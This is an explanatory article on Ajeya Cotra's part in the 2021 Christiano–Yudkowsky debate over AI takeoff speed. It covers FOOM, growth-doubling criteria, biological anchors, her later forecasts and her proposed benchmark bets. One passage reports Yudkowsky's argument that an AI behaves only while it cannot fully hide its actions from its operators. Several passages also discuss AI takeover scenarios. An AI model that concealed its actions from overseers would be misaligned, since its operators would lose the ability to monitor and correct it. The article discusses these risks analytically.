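# Ajeya Cotra in the 2021 Christiano–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff

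## The dispute over AI takeoff and the 2021 transcripts

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human abilities. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it will last and how strange the world will already look when it begins. In a slow or soft takeoff, AI grows more useful each year and visibly speeds up the economy before it surpasses people at everything. In a fast or hard takeoff, the economy looks fairly normal until someone builds a system that surpasses human abilities within months, days or even hours.

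In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI would take off, and thousands of blog readers followed along. The Astral Codex Ten article *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats that debate as the prelude to the 2021 dispute. Hanson expected gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. In 2021, Yudkowsky debated the question again, this time with Paul Christiano, and Ajeya Cotra repeatedly interrupted to ask both men what they meant.

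### The participants and the transcripts

Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue what people intend. He thought the field had made almost no progress on it. Christiano had been one of OpenAI's top alignment researchers and was setting up a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, according to blog passages collected on the index page *Paul Christiano*. Cotra had written a long report forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her method, "biological anchors", estimates the computation needed to train such a system from biological quantities, such as the computation done in a human brain.

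The dispute began on 14 September 2021, when Yudkowsky posted section-by-section objections to Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" in a Discord chat. Christiano joined that evening and the two argued past midnight. Cotra took part in the two conversations that followed. The transcript of the first, from 20 and 21 September, came out on 25 November. The participants discussed chess programs and the stock market, then economic growth, animal brains and old forecasts, before trying at length, and with some exasperation, to agree on bets. The transcript of the second, from 22 to 24 September, came out on 6 December. Rob Bensinger of MIRI and the researchers Richard Ngo and Carl Shulman joined this conversation, which included an argument about why early versions of a technology should have little impact. On the last day Christiano and Yudkowsky talked alone.

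Bensinger posted the logs in the series *2021 MIRI Conversations*, and MIRI describes them as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Participants answer questions from several messages back, change their estimates mid-argument and occasionally misread each other for ten minutes at a time. Most of the numbers are guesses typed in a few seconds, so they deserve little weight.

### Takeoff, FOOM and GPT-3

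The participants use "FOOM" to mean very fast self-improvement by an AI system. The system designs a better version of itself, that version designs the next one faster, and so on. Slow takeoff doesn't exclude FOOM. Christiano expected it too, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would come before it.

There is also no agreed way to measure takeoff. A later report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which extends Cotra's framework, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. In 2018, Christiano instead used the growth of the world economy, which was also the measure under discussion in 2021.

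The best-known AI system at the time was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. Language models are neural networks trained to predict text. GPT-3 could continue almost any passage plausibly and handle many small text tasks, but its output easily became incoherent. Christiano called it "still really dumb", and Yudkowsky thought it had few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". Codex, a related model for writing computer code, had just appeared and could produce a simple asteroids game in a demonstration. Christiano thought the demo was far better than any before it, but that Codex was still not useful.

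Both men agreed that GPT-3 would not FOOM however long it ran; Christiano said it would just keep producing one web page after another. They disagreed about what was missing. In MIRI's summary, Christiano thought GPT-3 was already essentially AGI technology and needed steady scaling with more computing power over the coming decades. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work.) Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that it would probably take people by surprise when it arrived.

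### Christiano's case

The essay's two premises are that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact as a good one. If both are true, very powerful AI will arrive before incredibly powerful AI. Christiano estimated that the gap would be years long.

Investors' incentives strengthen the argument. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, Christiano reasoned, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train one that merely transformed the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Investors who foresee this will fund the earlier system, so he expected spending to climb long before AGI. In 2021 he put research and development at roughly $100 billion a year for computing hardware and $10 billion for AI, and he was betting on something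 more like trillions. A field with that much investment has already made its easy improvements, so a small team can no longer leap far ahead of everybody else.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to FOOM by considering how long an AI system would take to improve itself explosively if left alone. He said an AI that could do it in two hours would obviously be preceded by one that could do it in two years. Yudkowsky agreed, but disputed whether the two-year system would arrive more than two years before the two-hour one. If it didn't, the faster system would overtake it. Christiano guessed that the time needed halves about once a year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so on his guess the slower system has a head start of about thirteen years and finishes long before the faster one exists. If the time instead drops suddenly at some threshold, as Christiano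 took Yudkowsky to believe, the head start disappears. Their disagreement about FOOM was therefore over whether this time falls steadily or suddenly, and nobody had data on it.

Christiano also sketched how his curve would look from inside the AI industry. In the simplest model, human researchers double the output of AI about once a year. AI takes over the work when it becomes as fast as the humans, and the next doublings take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, adding up to one year. He considered this the most extreme fast takeoff that was plausible, and rather unlikely, because he expected people and AI working together to outpace AI alone for some time.

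### The four-year doubling

Christiano proposed a checkable definition of "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. During the debate he put actual growth at 3 to 4 percent, which doubles output in about twenty years.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a small model to show that the word "slow" is misleading here. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 percent of human output, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1 percent of human output, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary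 human growth carries it past a full doubling, which just barely meets the criterion for a slow takeoff.

AI's contribution to growth over those four years is about 2 percent, then 7, 20 and 50, and the doubling comes in the fifth year. People would have one or two clearly abnormal years of warning. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, the same model gives a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

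He was not certain his criterion would hold. In a later online discussion he put the chance of a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it at about 30 percent, and the chance of the wilder sort of world Yudkowsky described at 10 to 20 percent. Christiano had also believed that a one-year doubling of this kind would break every plausible historical precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the research group AI Impacts had searched estimates of past world output for doublings that were not preceded by a doubling four times as long. Two cases around the beginnings of agriculture qualified. A 300-year doubling after 1300 failed on a technicality, because an earlier doubling fell within the longer window. When a commenter pointed out the two agricultural cases, Christiano accepted the correction, though he distrusted the ancient figures.

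### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky thought it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AGI killed everyone.

Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's first premise, that worse versions of a technology will come before the better one, and agreed that somebody will always be able to point to them afterwards. He disputed the second, that these earlier versions will have much impact. He argued that a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations is "economically almost worthless", and that nobody can name a company that had 95 percent of Amazon's ideas a year earlier and now has 10 percent of its market value. He also argued that 95 percent of the technology for a self-replicating artificial bacterium does not bring even 10 percent of the impact, because the bacterium still can't copy itself. His favourite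 example was human evolution, since chimpanzees share nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have not built nuclear plants.

Yudkowsky's clearest example comes from reactor physics. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the ratio of their sizes. Suppose two piles start with the same number of neutrons, one with a factor of 0.999 and the other with 1.001. After ten thousand generations, the first has about one neutron left for every 22,000 it began with, and the second has about 22,000 for every one, although their factors differ by only a fifth of a percent. Self-improving AI might work the same way, with a system slightly too weak to build its successor fizzling out and a slightly better one improving rapidly. Christiano replied in the essay that mediocre self-improvers come before great ones. That is also true of the piles,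 but the pile with a factor of 0.999 produces no useful power.

A small increase in an AI's abilities can completely change its behavior if it crosses a threshold set by its environment. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to behave, but loses that reason once it can hide all of it.

Yudkowsky also pointed to the barriers that stop useful technology from being used. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the wait was for permission to sell it. Much of the developed world makes it hard to build houses and illegal for most foreigners to move there. An AI capable of helping with any of this would face the same rules, so he expected weak AI to have little effect on world output. He also thought world output was unlikely to change suddenly because it is the sum of so many processes with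 so many bottlenecks. AGI, in his view, would avoid these barriers by starting its own economy without seeking permission.

Christiano answered that housing and medicine were the wrong places to look for explosive growth. He expected it to begin in chips, data centres, factories, robots and solar panels, and he thought it unlikely that every jurisdiction on Earth would refuse to build them. This seems the better of the two arguments, since a boom in computing hardware does not require California to change its housing laws. But it did not address the deeper claim, because Yudkowsky could accept a boom in data centres and still expect the dangerous system to come from some odd project at the edge of the field.

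Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's view requires investors to know which path leads to AGI and to have already poured money into it, which he thought real investors rarely manage. He had been reading about the troubles of the Chinese property firm Evergrande for weeks before 20 September, when markets dipped sharply over it. He asked why wise investment should force the effects of AI to arrive early and smoothly if the most heavily traded markets in the world can react that late. Christiano noted for readers that the market had fallen 1.5 percent since Friday, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself.

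### Innovation and industry

On 21 September, Yudkowsky and Christiano found a description of their disagreement that both could accept. Yudkowsky suggested that one of them was thinking of AGI as an innovation and the other as a performance measure across a large industry. Christiano used this contrast to argue his position. He said that innovations come from few people and can arrive abruptly, but they start small, and by the time they matter to the world they have become industries with large budgets and fairly predictable progress. He cited computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars, trains and solar panels as examples. Deep learning, the family of methods behind GPT-3, looked to him like "an absolutely stereotypical industry" in the middle of scaling up.

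Christiano accepted nuclear weapons as an exception and asked Yudkowsky for another example that was equally abrupt. He thought even the bomb was less abrupt than what Yudkowsky expected of AI. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars. A few more years and a few more tens of billions would have bought a significant but not insane improvement in destruction per dollar. He also thought it was no coincidence that the country that built the bomb accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending.

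Yudkowsky was unimpressed. He said that method could also dismiss the atomic bomb, by plotting destruction against the whole arms industry's spending instead of per bomb. He also cited the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, and Christiano answered that it had to get much better before it mattered. The result depends on the choice of measure. A graph of explosive power per weapon jumps in 1945, while a graph of military power per dollar may hardly move, and neither man had shown which graph AGI would resemble.

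The comparison became even less useful when Yudkowsky said he expected disaster largely because he expected AGI to be different. If it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would worry about it no more than he worried about those. Christiano agreed that this sounded right, but complained that Yudkowsky offered no short-term predictions about how AI would be different.

Christiano believed he was predicting that AI would continue to look like other technologies, and he recognised that Yudkowsky believed the same about his own forecast. In the second transcript, Yudkowsky observed that each of them thought his model followed "from observing the present-day world", so each was disappointed when he asked the other for a bold prediction about the next few years. Christiano predicted that AI would gradually become more useful, but Yudkowsky's view also allowed for this right up to the end.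 Yudkowsky considered surprising results from small teams normal, and Christiano could explain them by the small number of people who had been working in the field. Cotra remarked that both men seemed to think evolution and the history of technology supported their views. With many of her questions in the two conversations, she tried to find something short of AGI that one of them would expect and the other would not.

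## Cotra's own view of continuity and trends

Most of the remarks Cotra made on her own behalf put her close to Christiano. They are shorter than the messages in which she restated one man's view to the other, which she did for much of the debate. Many of her longest messages begin with words like "I think Paul's view would say", or ask Yudkowsky whether he accepts a summary of his position. Those messages show how she understood the two men's views, but much less about her own.

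### What she said for herself

On the afternoon of 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky were looking for events that would favour Yudkowsky's view. Cotra suggested a small model that learns how to learn video games and then picks up an unfamiliar one in a couple of subjective hours. Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted this. Cotra said no, but it would be an upward trend break, a result well above the earlier trend, and "eliezer thinks those should happen more than we do". By "we" she meant Christiano and herself. She also called the result "anti-bio-anchor", so she would have counted it against her own report.

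A weaker sign comes from the conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky held the next day. Shulman argued there that when thousands or millions of people contribute to a technology, their inventions average out into fairly steady progress. He expected AI to accelerate wildly once it was improving its own hardware and software, but an unprecedented algorithmic leap at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle". Cotra gave this a thumbs-up. One emoji can't endorse every step of a long message, though it fits the pattern of the first transcript, where she left six such marks, all on Christiano's messages. (At least one of them only acknowledged a correction.)

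She also argued with Yudkowsky about regulation, which he expected to keep weak AI from affecting the economy much. Cotra thought huge gains could come from mostly unregulated industries that don't deal with the public, such as chip design, software, manufacturing and shipping logistics. She gave the example of Google, which already used machine learning to share out work among its AI chips. Yudkowsky said this use would soon reach a ceiling, and that even ten times as many programmers might not lift world output much. Cotra's point was that nobody had stopped Google from doing this and probably nobody would stop the next improvement, not that the chip example would grow into something enormous.

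Shulman and Yudkowsky continued the argument that night in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, and Cotra rejoined the next morning. She wrote that if Yudkowsky counted the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, as the kind of big innovation that would lead to AGI, "I'm not sure we disagree". The past trend in software already includes inventions like the transformer, so anyone who extends the trend is assuming more of them. She thought extending it also assumes more human foolishness, since the past trend came from a world with plenty of it. This is a good argument as long as future inventions are about as large and as frequent as past ones. It does not cover an invention much larger than the transformer, and she understood Yudkowsky to expect one or a few of those.

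When Yudkowsky asked how independently people at Open Philanthropy had formed their opinions, Cotra answered that few of them were independent of Shulman, "the source of all opinions". She was exaggerating for effect, but her agreement with Christiano and Shulman is still not a third independent judgment.

"Intermediate" describes Cotra's role in the conversation, but is a poor description of what she believed in 2021. The best evidence for placing her further from Christiano is her remark to him on 21 September that it was not obvious to her that Yudkowsky imagined much more jumpiness in the technology than Christiano did. Yudkowsky had said that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours in the middle of a FOOM, or a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano also expected it to take roughly a couple of years. Cotra suspected that the two disagreed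 more about the impact of earlier systems. Her remarks are about Yudkowsky's views, which they place closer to Christiano's, so they don't show that her own were further away.

### How long an AI needs to FOOM

Cotra asked Christiano, who was using time to FOOM as his measure, whether even the systems of 2021 had a finite one. She would instead have said that, for any length of time, some amount of money would build a system able to FOOM within it, and that this amount was falling. She guessed it was then quadrillions of dollars. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could scale GPT-3 to FOOM for a quadrillion dollars, and Cotra agreed that the money would probably have to be spent on a different architecture.

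On Christiano's measure, a system that would never improve itself has an infinite time, so the measure must jump to a finite number at some later system. Cotra's measure avoids this jump because it puts a price on a system nobody has built yet. It is close to the method of her report, which estimated when people could afford to train a transformative system. Steadily falling prices would not settle the argument, though. If a system that FOOMs in two hours costs only slightly more than one that needs two years, both could become affordable within months of each other. Cotra's measure differs from Christiano's, but it is still a falling trend line and doesn't bring her nearer to Yudkowsky.

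Cotra then suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how long the FOOM time would be when it first became finite. She thought Yudkowsky expected it to be pretty short, while Christiano expected it to be pretty long and then keep falling. Christiano said this was "probably the main important disagreement". He added that nobody would build one of the early systems, since it would take a big engineering project to make something uselessly slow. Cotra asked whether people would therefore drive progress until the FOOM time became a bit shorter than the time human researchers needed, and he agreed.

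Christiano's guess of one halving a year gives the two-year system a thirteen-year head start over the two-hour one, but only if AI does little to speed up the work. Suppose the first halving takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, following the pattern Christiano gave for AI output when AI takes over its own development. The thirteen halvings then take just under two years. The two-hour system appears about two hours before the two-year system finishes, so they finish together. If the first halving takes only six months, the two-hour system finishes about a year earlier than the two-year one.

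A steady fall in the FOOM time therefore does not guarantee a long warning. The FOOM time also has to keep halving at roughly the human pace until late in the process. Christiano expected that it would, and his figure of thirteen years depends entirely on this assumption.

### Chimps, elephants and dinosaurs

Yudkowsky expected better software to beat more hardware by a growing margin as AGI approached. Cotra asked how much of this depended on his view of human evolution. As she understood it, he thought humans had pulled ahead of chimps through a small change in the brain's "software" that made bigger brains more worthwhile. She asked what he would change his mind about if raw brain size turned out to explain most of the difference. Yudkowsky said that would be a pretty different world, in which intelligence was less scary.

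Yudkowsky argued in part that if bigger brains were all it took, evolution should have produced human intelligence much sooner. Cotra had looked for a calculation of this in his earlier paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and found only qualitative statements. She thought it "very plausible" instead that intelligence didn't help most animals very much, selection for it was weak to moderate, and bigger brains simply took a few million years to evolve.

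Yudkowsky pointed to elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as human ones. Cotra replied that elephant brains have fewer synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and so do less computation by the usual conversion. She asked how long the process should have taken, and he said early dinosaurs should have managed it. She asked again, "is there a calculation?" He had no citation ready, but described a calculation somebody could do. It would assume that survival improves smoothly with intelligence, that intelligence increases smoothly with brain size, and that energy use rises in proportion to brain activity. He expected that fitting these curves to humans and their ancestors would show that large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because a bigger brain would have used a smaller share of a bigger body's energy. Cotra said she would think about it, but that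 the result should depend on how much general intelligence actually helped survival.

Shulman and Yudkowsky later discussed this again with more figures. Shulman said elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, where they seem to control fine movements such as those of the trunk. The human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's. He also cited work finding that brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power of 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons would make a rodent's brain about 40 times heavier and a primate's about 13 times. The primate scaling looks like an improvement in hardware, which neither side had been arguing for.

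Responding to Cotra's suggestion, Shulman guessed that intelligence might benefit elephants or orcas a tenth to a quarter as much as it benefits humans. But elephants weigh about forty times as much as humans, and even after allowing for their slower metabolism, he did not find the available explanations fully satisfying. Cotra's story remained possible, but nobody did the calculation she had asked for.

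Cotra got a partial concession from Yudkowsky. She pointed out that he had argued for an algorithmic innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but hadn't yet argued for a major one between chimps and humans. He replied that the latter was "not mandated by the model the same way", and apologised for having misread her original question. He still expected a substantial number of changes to the brain's algorithms between chimps and humans, but was less confident of these than of the older difference between dinosaurs and hominids.

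She followed up the next day, writing that if brain size might explain most of the gap between chimps and humans, he should be more open to AGI arriving through slow grinding on existing methods. She also asked why the matching innovation in AI had to lie in the future, when it might have been neural networks in the 1960s or backpropagation, the standard way of training them, in the 1980s.

### The Wright Flyer

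Yudkowsky answered that Cotra was confusing two levels. The Wright Flyer did not need completely new materials to be the first aeroplane that worked, and studying what earlier vehicles were made of would not have helped anyone much to predict it. In his words, "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." He thought AGI could likewise use familiar ingredients and still arrive as a surprise. His view allowed for profitable earlier technologies, but he did not see AGI as the culmination of their development.

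Cotra's reply is the clearest statement of the continuity view in the debate, although she gave it as Christiano's view. On this view, progress is continuous on measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as cost per mile travelled. Almost nobody was trying to improve "height flown", so its sudden jump at Kitty Hawk is no surprise. A great deal of investment followed before aircraft changed the travel industry. She thought Christiano would compare Kitty Hawk to something like AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that changed many people's minds about deep learning, while Yudkowsky would compare it to AGI itself.

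Speaking for herself, she applied the same test to AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, which Yudkowsky had mocked as a search for large bridges. She thought the survey measured how often someone finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology when other people are already spending heavily on it, so bridges and AI needed to have only that heavy spending in common.

Bensinger replied that how bad a prototype is depends mostly on the physics of the particular technology, so he doubted that a list of other inventions could show that the first AGI and its early successors would be as feeble as the Wright Flyer. Cotra answered that nobody was using the list to forecast AI's peak impact. Bensinger said he had been asking about the beginning, and she did not return to the point. His objection is strong because Cotra's version of continuity applies only to the measures that people are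 already working to improve. If they are raising benchmark scores and the dangerous ability is something else, that ability can still appear abruptly.

### Trend extrapolation and Moravec

On 21 September, Christiano and colleagues discussed how to turn continuity into a forecast. Cotra said that Christiano first looks at how past effort led to cheaper computation and better software. He measures software by the computation needed for a fixed task or by benchmark scores. He then projects how fast effort will grow across the industry, perhaps adjusting for investors becoming less short-sighted, and uses that projection to extend the trends.

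She offered this as a summary of what Christiano did, but it closely resembles her own report, and she defended it as her own. When Yudkowsky complained about enormous models that did nothing impressive, she asked why GPT-3 did not count in the method's favour. It was much better than GPT-2 with little change in design, and researchers had already published the trend relating size to performance. Yudkowsky accepted GPT-3 as noticeable evidence for Christiano's view, but he compared such successes to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller, because the forecaster loses more when the trend stops than he gained while it lasted.

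Cotra asked Yudkowsky whether he thought Christiano would have extended the wrong trends in the past, and Yudkowsky mostly thought so. He imagined somebody using Christiano's style of reasoning 20,000 years ago, who would have noted that hominids could still eat only what their niche offered and that their handaxes did not compare with wasp stings. Christiano thought the acceleration of brains and then of culture was already obvious by then. It is hard to put much trust in either man's account of what he would have predicted at that time.

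Yudkowsky's more recent example was the roboticist Hans Moravec. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had predicted computer chips very well, then failed completely when he tried to use them to predict human-level AI. Yudkowsky remembered Moravec's date for human-level AI as about 2010, and Christiano remembered it as 2030. They looked it up during the chat. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had estimated that a humanlike computer needs ten trillion operations a second, and that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

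Moravec had therefore given both dates. Cotra thought he wanted readers to focus on the cheap machine, because many people would need to experiment with such computers before anyone built AI, and she recalled that critics had faulted him for not modelling this explicitly. Yudkowsky saw this as an example of how a trend comes to look right in hindsight, when people can choose which line to read. Christiano conceded that the focus on small computers made little sense in advance. Yudkowsky's more important complaint was that Moravec's calculation left out a second curve, algorithmic progress.

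### The biological anchors report and her later forecasts

Cotra's 2020 report follows Moravec in starting from the brain's computing power, but she also estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a system. That estimate was the one that turned out to be wrong.

In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander called Cotra's report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. He credited it with predicting the AI boom and the continued improvement of larger models, but he now considered its forecast of transformative AI in the 2050s much too late. In the comments on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he attributed this to Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress. She had taken it from an OpenAI study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, the only study of the subject at the time, and rounded it down.

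The study found that the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition result halved about every 16 months. At that rate, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of about 180 in ten years. If the halving takes eight months, the factor is about 33,000, so a modest error in the rate can move a forecast by decades. Christiano had relied on the same study in 2021, when he guessed that the computation needed for FOOM would fall by significantly less than half each year.

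A commenter suggested that even if Cotra had got this figure right, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. She later shortened her forecast, in line with the general mood, and said she did so mostly because of thinking and talking to people, and much less because of events. Alexander replied that she had little freedom over the figure and that rounding it up would still have given a date far too late. The commenter pointed out that her update had changed about five other things. That shows she could have adjusted other things, but it isn't evidence that social pressure determined the original number, and the commenter admitted that the suspicion was hard to test.

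Her more recent writing on takeoff is further from Christiano's 2021 position. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she compares views by how fast physical technology would advance after AI automates scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view, AI improves itself for months while batteries, materials and spacecraft hardly change, and then centuries of progress happen in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must also automate its own factories, so people see physical changes earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She notes that the AI's abilities could grow smoothly throughout the fast version, but people outside the AI companies would still experience it as sudden.

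Cotra's own expectation combines parts of Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. In October 2025 she told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every remote computer task in the early 2030s. Like Christiano, she expected weaker systems to have changed the world a good deal by then. She placed the view in Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at the far extreme, with a spectrum of views between it and the mainstream. But she estimates that the time from automated AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence is maybe twelve months, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (Wiblin, 2026). In 2021 Christiano had described a final run of doublings lasting about a year as the most extreme takeoff he found plausible. The two periods don't start and end at quite the same points,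 but she now treats something like his extreme case as a serious expectation.

Her short-term forecasts have missed in both directions. In January 2026 she reported in Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about almost every AI benchmark for 2025. She had also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion, but they reached about $30.5 billion. She suspected that a low starting estimate explained part of the miss. She predicted that the record time horizon would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026, meaning that the best AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours.

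She withdrew that forecast within two months. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reported that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66. She now guessed that AI would reach more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She reasoned that month-long projects are easier to divide than hour-long ones, so AI agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to keep going on projects of almost any size. She kept her estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, but wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend she could extend to say it wouldn't happen soon.

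## Her proposed bets on AI progress, and why Yudkowsky declined them

On the afternoon of 21 September, Yudkowsky said he didn't think he knew much about "the before-end-of-days". The participants half-jokingly called the final period around the arrival of AGI the "end of days". He had also been arguing that Christiano's style of forecasting regularly fails. Cotra thought that someone with such definite views about the end should also have views about the years before it, and she spent much of the next hour trying to get him to bet on one of them.

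### From late disagreement to early disagreement

Cotra argued that because Yudkowsky was more confident than most people that powerful AGI was near, his forecasts eventually had to differ from those of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. She reasoned that he should therefore already disagree with them about something smaller and earlier. Yudkowsky presented his view as more uncertain than Christiano's and open to almost anything. Cotra replied that it was narrower, because it put more probability on powerful AGI arriving soon.

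Yudkowsky agreed that he would defy the superforecasters "in the terminal phase". Cotra asked why defying them became so much easier at the end. He answered that bets can no longer settle by then, and that the superforecasters might also have started to expect disaster. This explains why nobody could collect on such a bet, but not why he knew so much more about the end than about the years before it.

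The weak step in her argument is the last one. Suppose one forecaster gives a sudden catastrophe a 10 percent chance each year and another gives it 1 percent, and both expect it to come without warning. If they agree about everything else, they have no earlier event to bet on, and their only evidence is that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. The chance of five years without one is 59 percent on the first view and 95 percent on the second. An observer who initially thought each forecaster equally likely to be right would still give the first a 38 percent chance after those five years, so this evidence would settle the disagreement slowly.

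Yudkowsky's view did have more content than this. Cotra pointed out that if AGI needs a deep insight, some things should be impossible until somebody has it. Half an hour later, he offered a version of that test by listing things AI would probably not manage before the end. He expected to be wrong about a few, and said that being wrong about more than half would be a bad sign for him. So her conclusion was right about Yudkowsky, even though her argument doesn't work for every possible view.

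### The bet with Caplan

Cotra had supported her first premise by saying that Yudkowsky expected "2/3 doom by 2030", a figure he had never given. She had inferred it from a bet he made in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist in such a bet pays the pessimist in advance and gets back more if the world survives. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky therefore stands to gain or lose $100, which is an even bet. Cotra had misread the odds as two to one, and said so when readers asked where the figure came from.

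Even odds don't imply a 50 percent chance of doom either, because Yudkowsky can use the money for thirteen years. If he could earn 5 percent a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $189, and he would break even if the chance of doom were only about 6 percent. He also said the bet was partly humorous and did not represent a firm view. In 2016 he had written that his behaviour seemed to imply a planning horizon of 8 to 40 years.

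Cotra's argument still works without the number, because it only requires Yudkowsky to disagree with the superforecasters eventually, and he had agreed that he would. But she had also asked him whether he really had no disagreements with them before 2030, and that question is much weaker without the number, since someone whose horizon extends into the 2050s could easily have none.

### What Cotra offered

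While Christiano and colleagues argued over terms, Cotra suggested several questions. She asked whether AI coding models would double or quadruple programmers' productivity before the end of days, and whether somebody would train a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. She also asked about the wages of top researchers. Yudkowsky gave no estimates. The parameter question would have made a poor bet anyway. Alibaba described a model of that size within weeks, but it used only a small part of the network for any given word, so its total size was a poor guide to its abilities. A bet on productivity would have needed a clearer measure, since programmers can write twice as much code without releasing twice as much software.

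Her more serious offers concerned benchmarks, standard sets of test problems on which researchers compare models. She was surprised that Yudkowsky wouldn't bet on progress beating Christiano's expectations on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. She asked whether he would bet on six benchmarks if his concern was that a single one could go either way by luck. On 22 September she restated the offer as a bet that more than K of N measures would break upward within two or three years. She offered to find somebody to choose the benchmarks, and was equally happy to bet on downward breaks.

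An example with invented numbers shows why she liked the basket. Suppose Christiano gives each of six benchmarks a 10 percent chance of an upward break and Yudkowsky gives each 30 percent. If the benchmarks are independent, the probability of three or more breaks is about 1.6 percent on Christiano's figures and 26 percent on Yudkowsky's. Three or more breaks would favour Yudkowsky's view by about sixteen to one, whereas a break in one benchmark, considered alone, would favour it by only three to one. But even on Yudkowsky's figures, there would be fewer than three breaks about three-quarters of the time, and that result would favour Christiano's view by only about 1.3 to one.

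Benchmarks are not independent, though. If a single new training method lifted all six together, six breaks would be no more informative than one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes a similar case, in which progress on three measures of AI ability sped up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. Progress on a fourth measure, built from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, continued on its earlier trend. Counting the first three as separate wins would have meant counting much the same event three times.

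Cotra also wanted to bet on the trend relating model size to performance, which does not require predicting how quickly companies will build larger models. A company that suddenly spends ten times as much can produce a sharp rise in performance without any new idea. But if a model does much better than its size predicts, somebody has found a better method, and Yudkowsky expected better methods to matter more than Christiano did. Christiano agreed that any big break in this trend would be significant evidence. The speed-up that Epoch AI found does not directly test this bet, because it is a change in scores over time, not in scores relative to model size.

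### Why Yudkowsky declined

Yudkowsky's main objection was that he and Christiano would both start from what a superforecaster would predict. Before betting on MATH, he wanted to know that Christiano wasn't using the same default as he was. He imagined pointing out that AI was passing through the human range faster each time, then protesting "No that is MY trend" when Christiano adopted the trend and bet on it too. Cotra answered that Christiano would just use model size and didn't need a trend in trends.

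Yudkowsky also distrusted benchmarks. Once researchers compete on a score, they find ways to raise it, even if the underlying ability doesn't improve as much. He therefore expected measured trends to continue at least a little longer, and looked for real surprises elsewhere. He thought people's sense of whether a model is intelligent would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on. Cotra had suggested a bet of this kind, on how much sense people found in a language model's output.

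Yudkowsky thought trends would sometimes break upward, but he couldn't say which. He said that in 2015 he could not have named the board game Go as the next surprise. This is a good reason to refuse a bet on MATH alone, but not to refuse the basket. Cotra told him that his view must be about the probability of each break, or the expected number of them. Yudkowsky compared the bet to buying insurance against sharp moves in the stock market, and complained that Christiano would want to sell at the market price. Cotra couldn't see why Christiano, who trusted markets more than Yudkowsky did, should sell for less.

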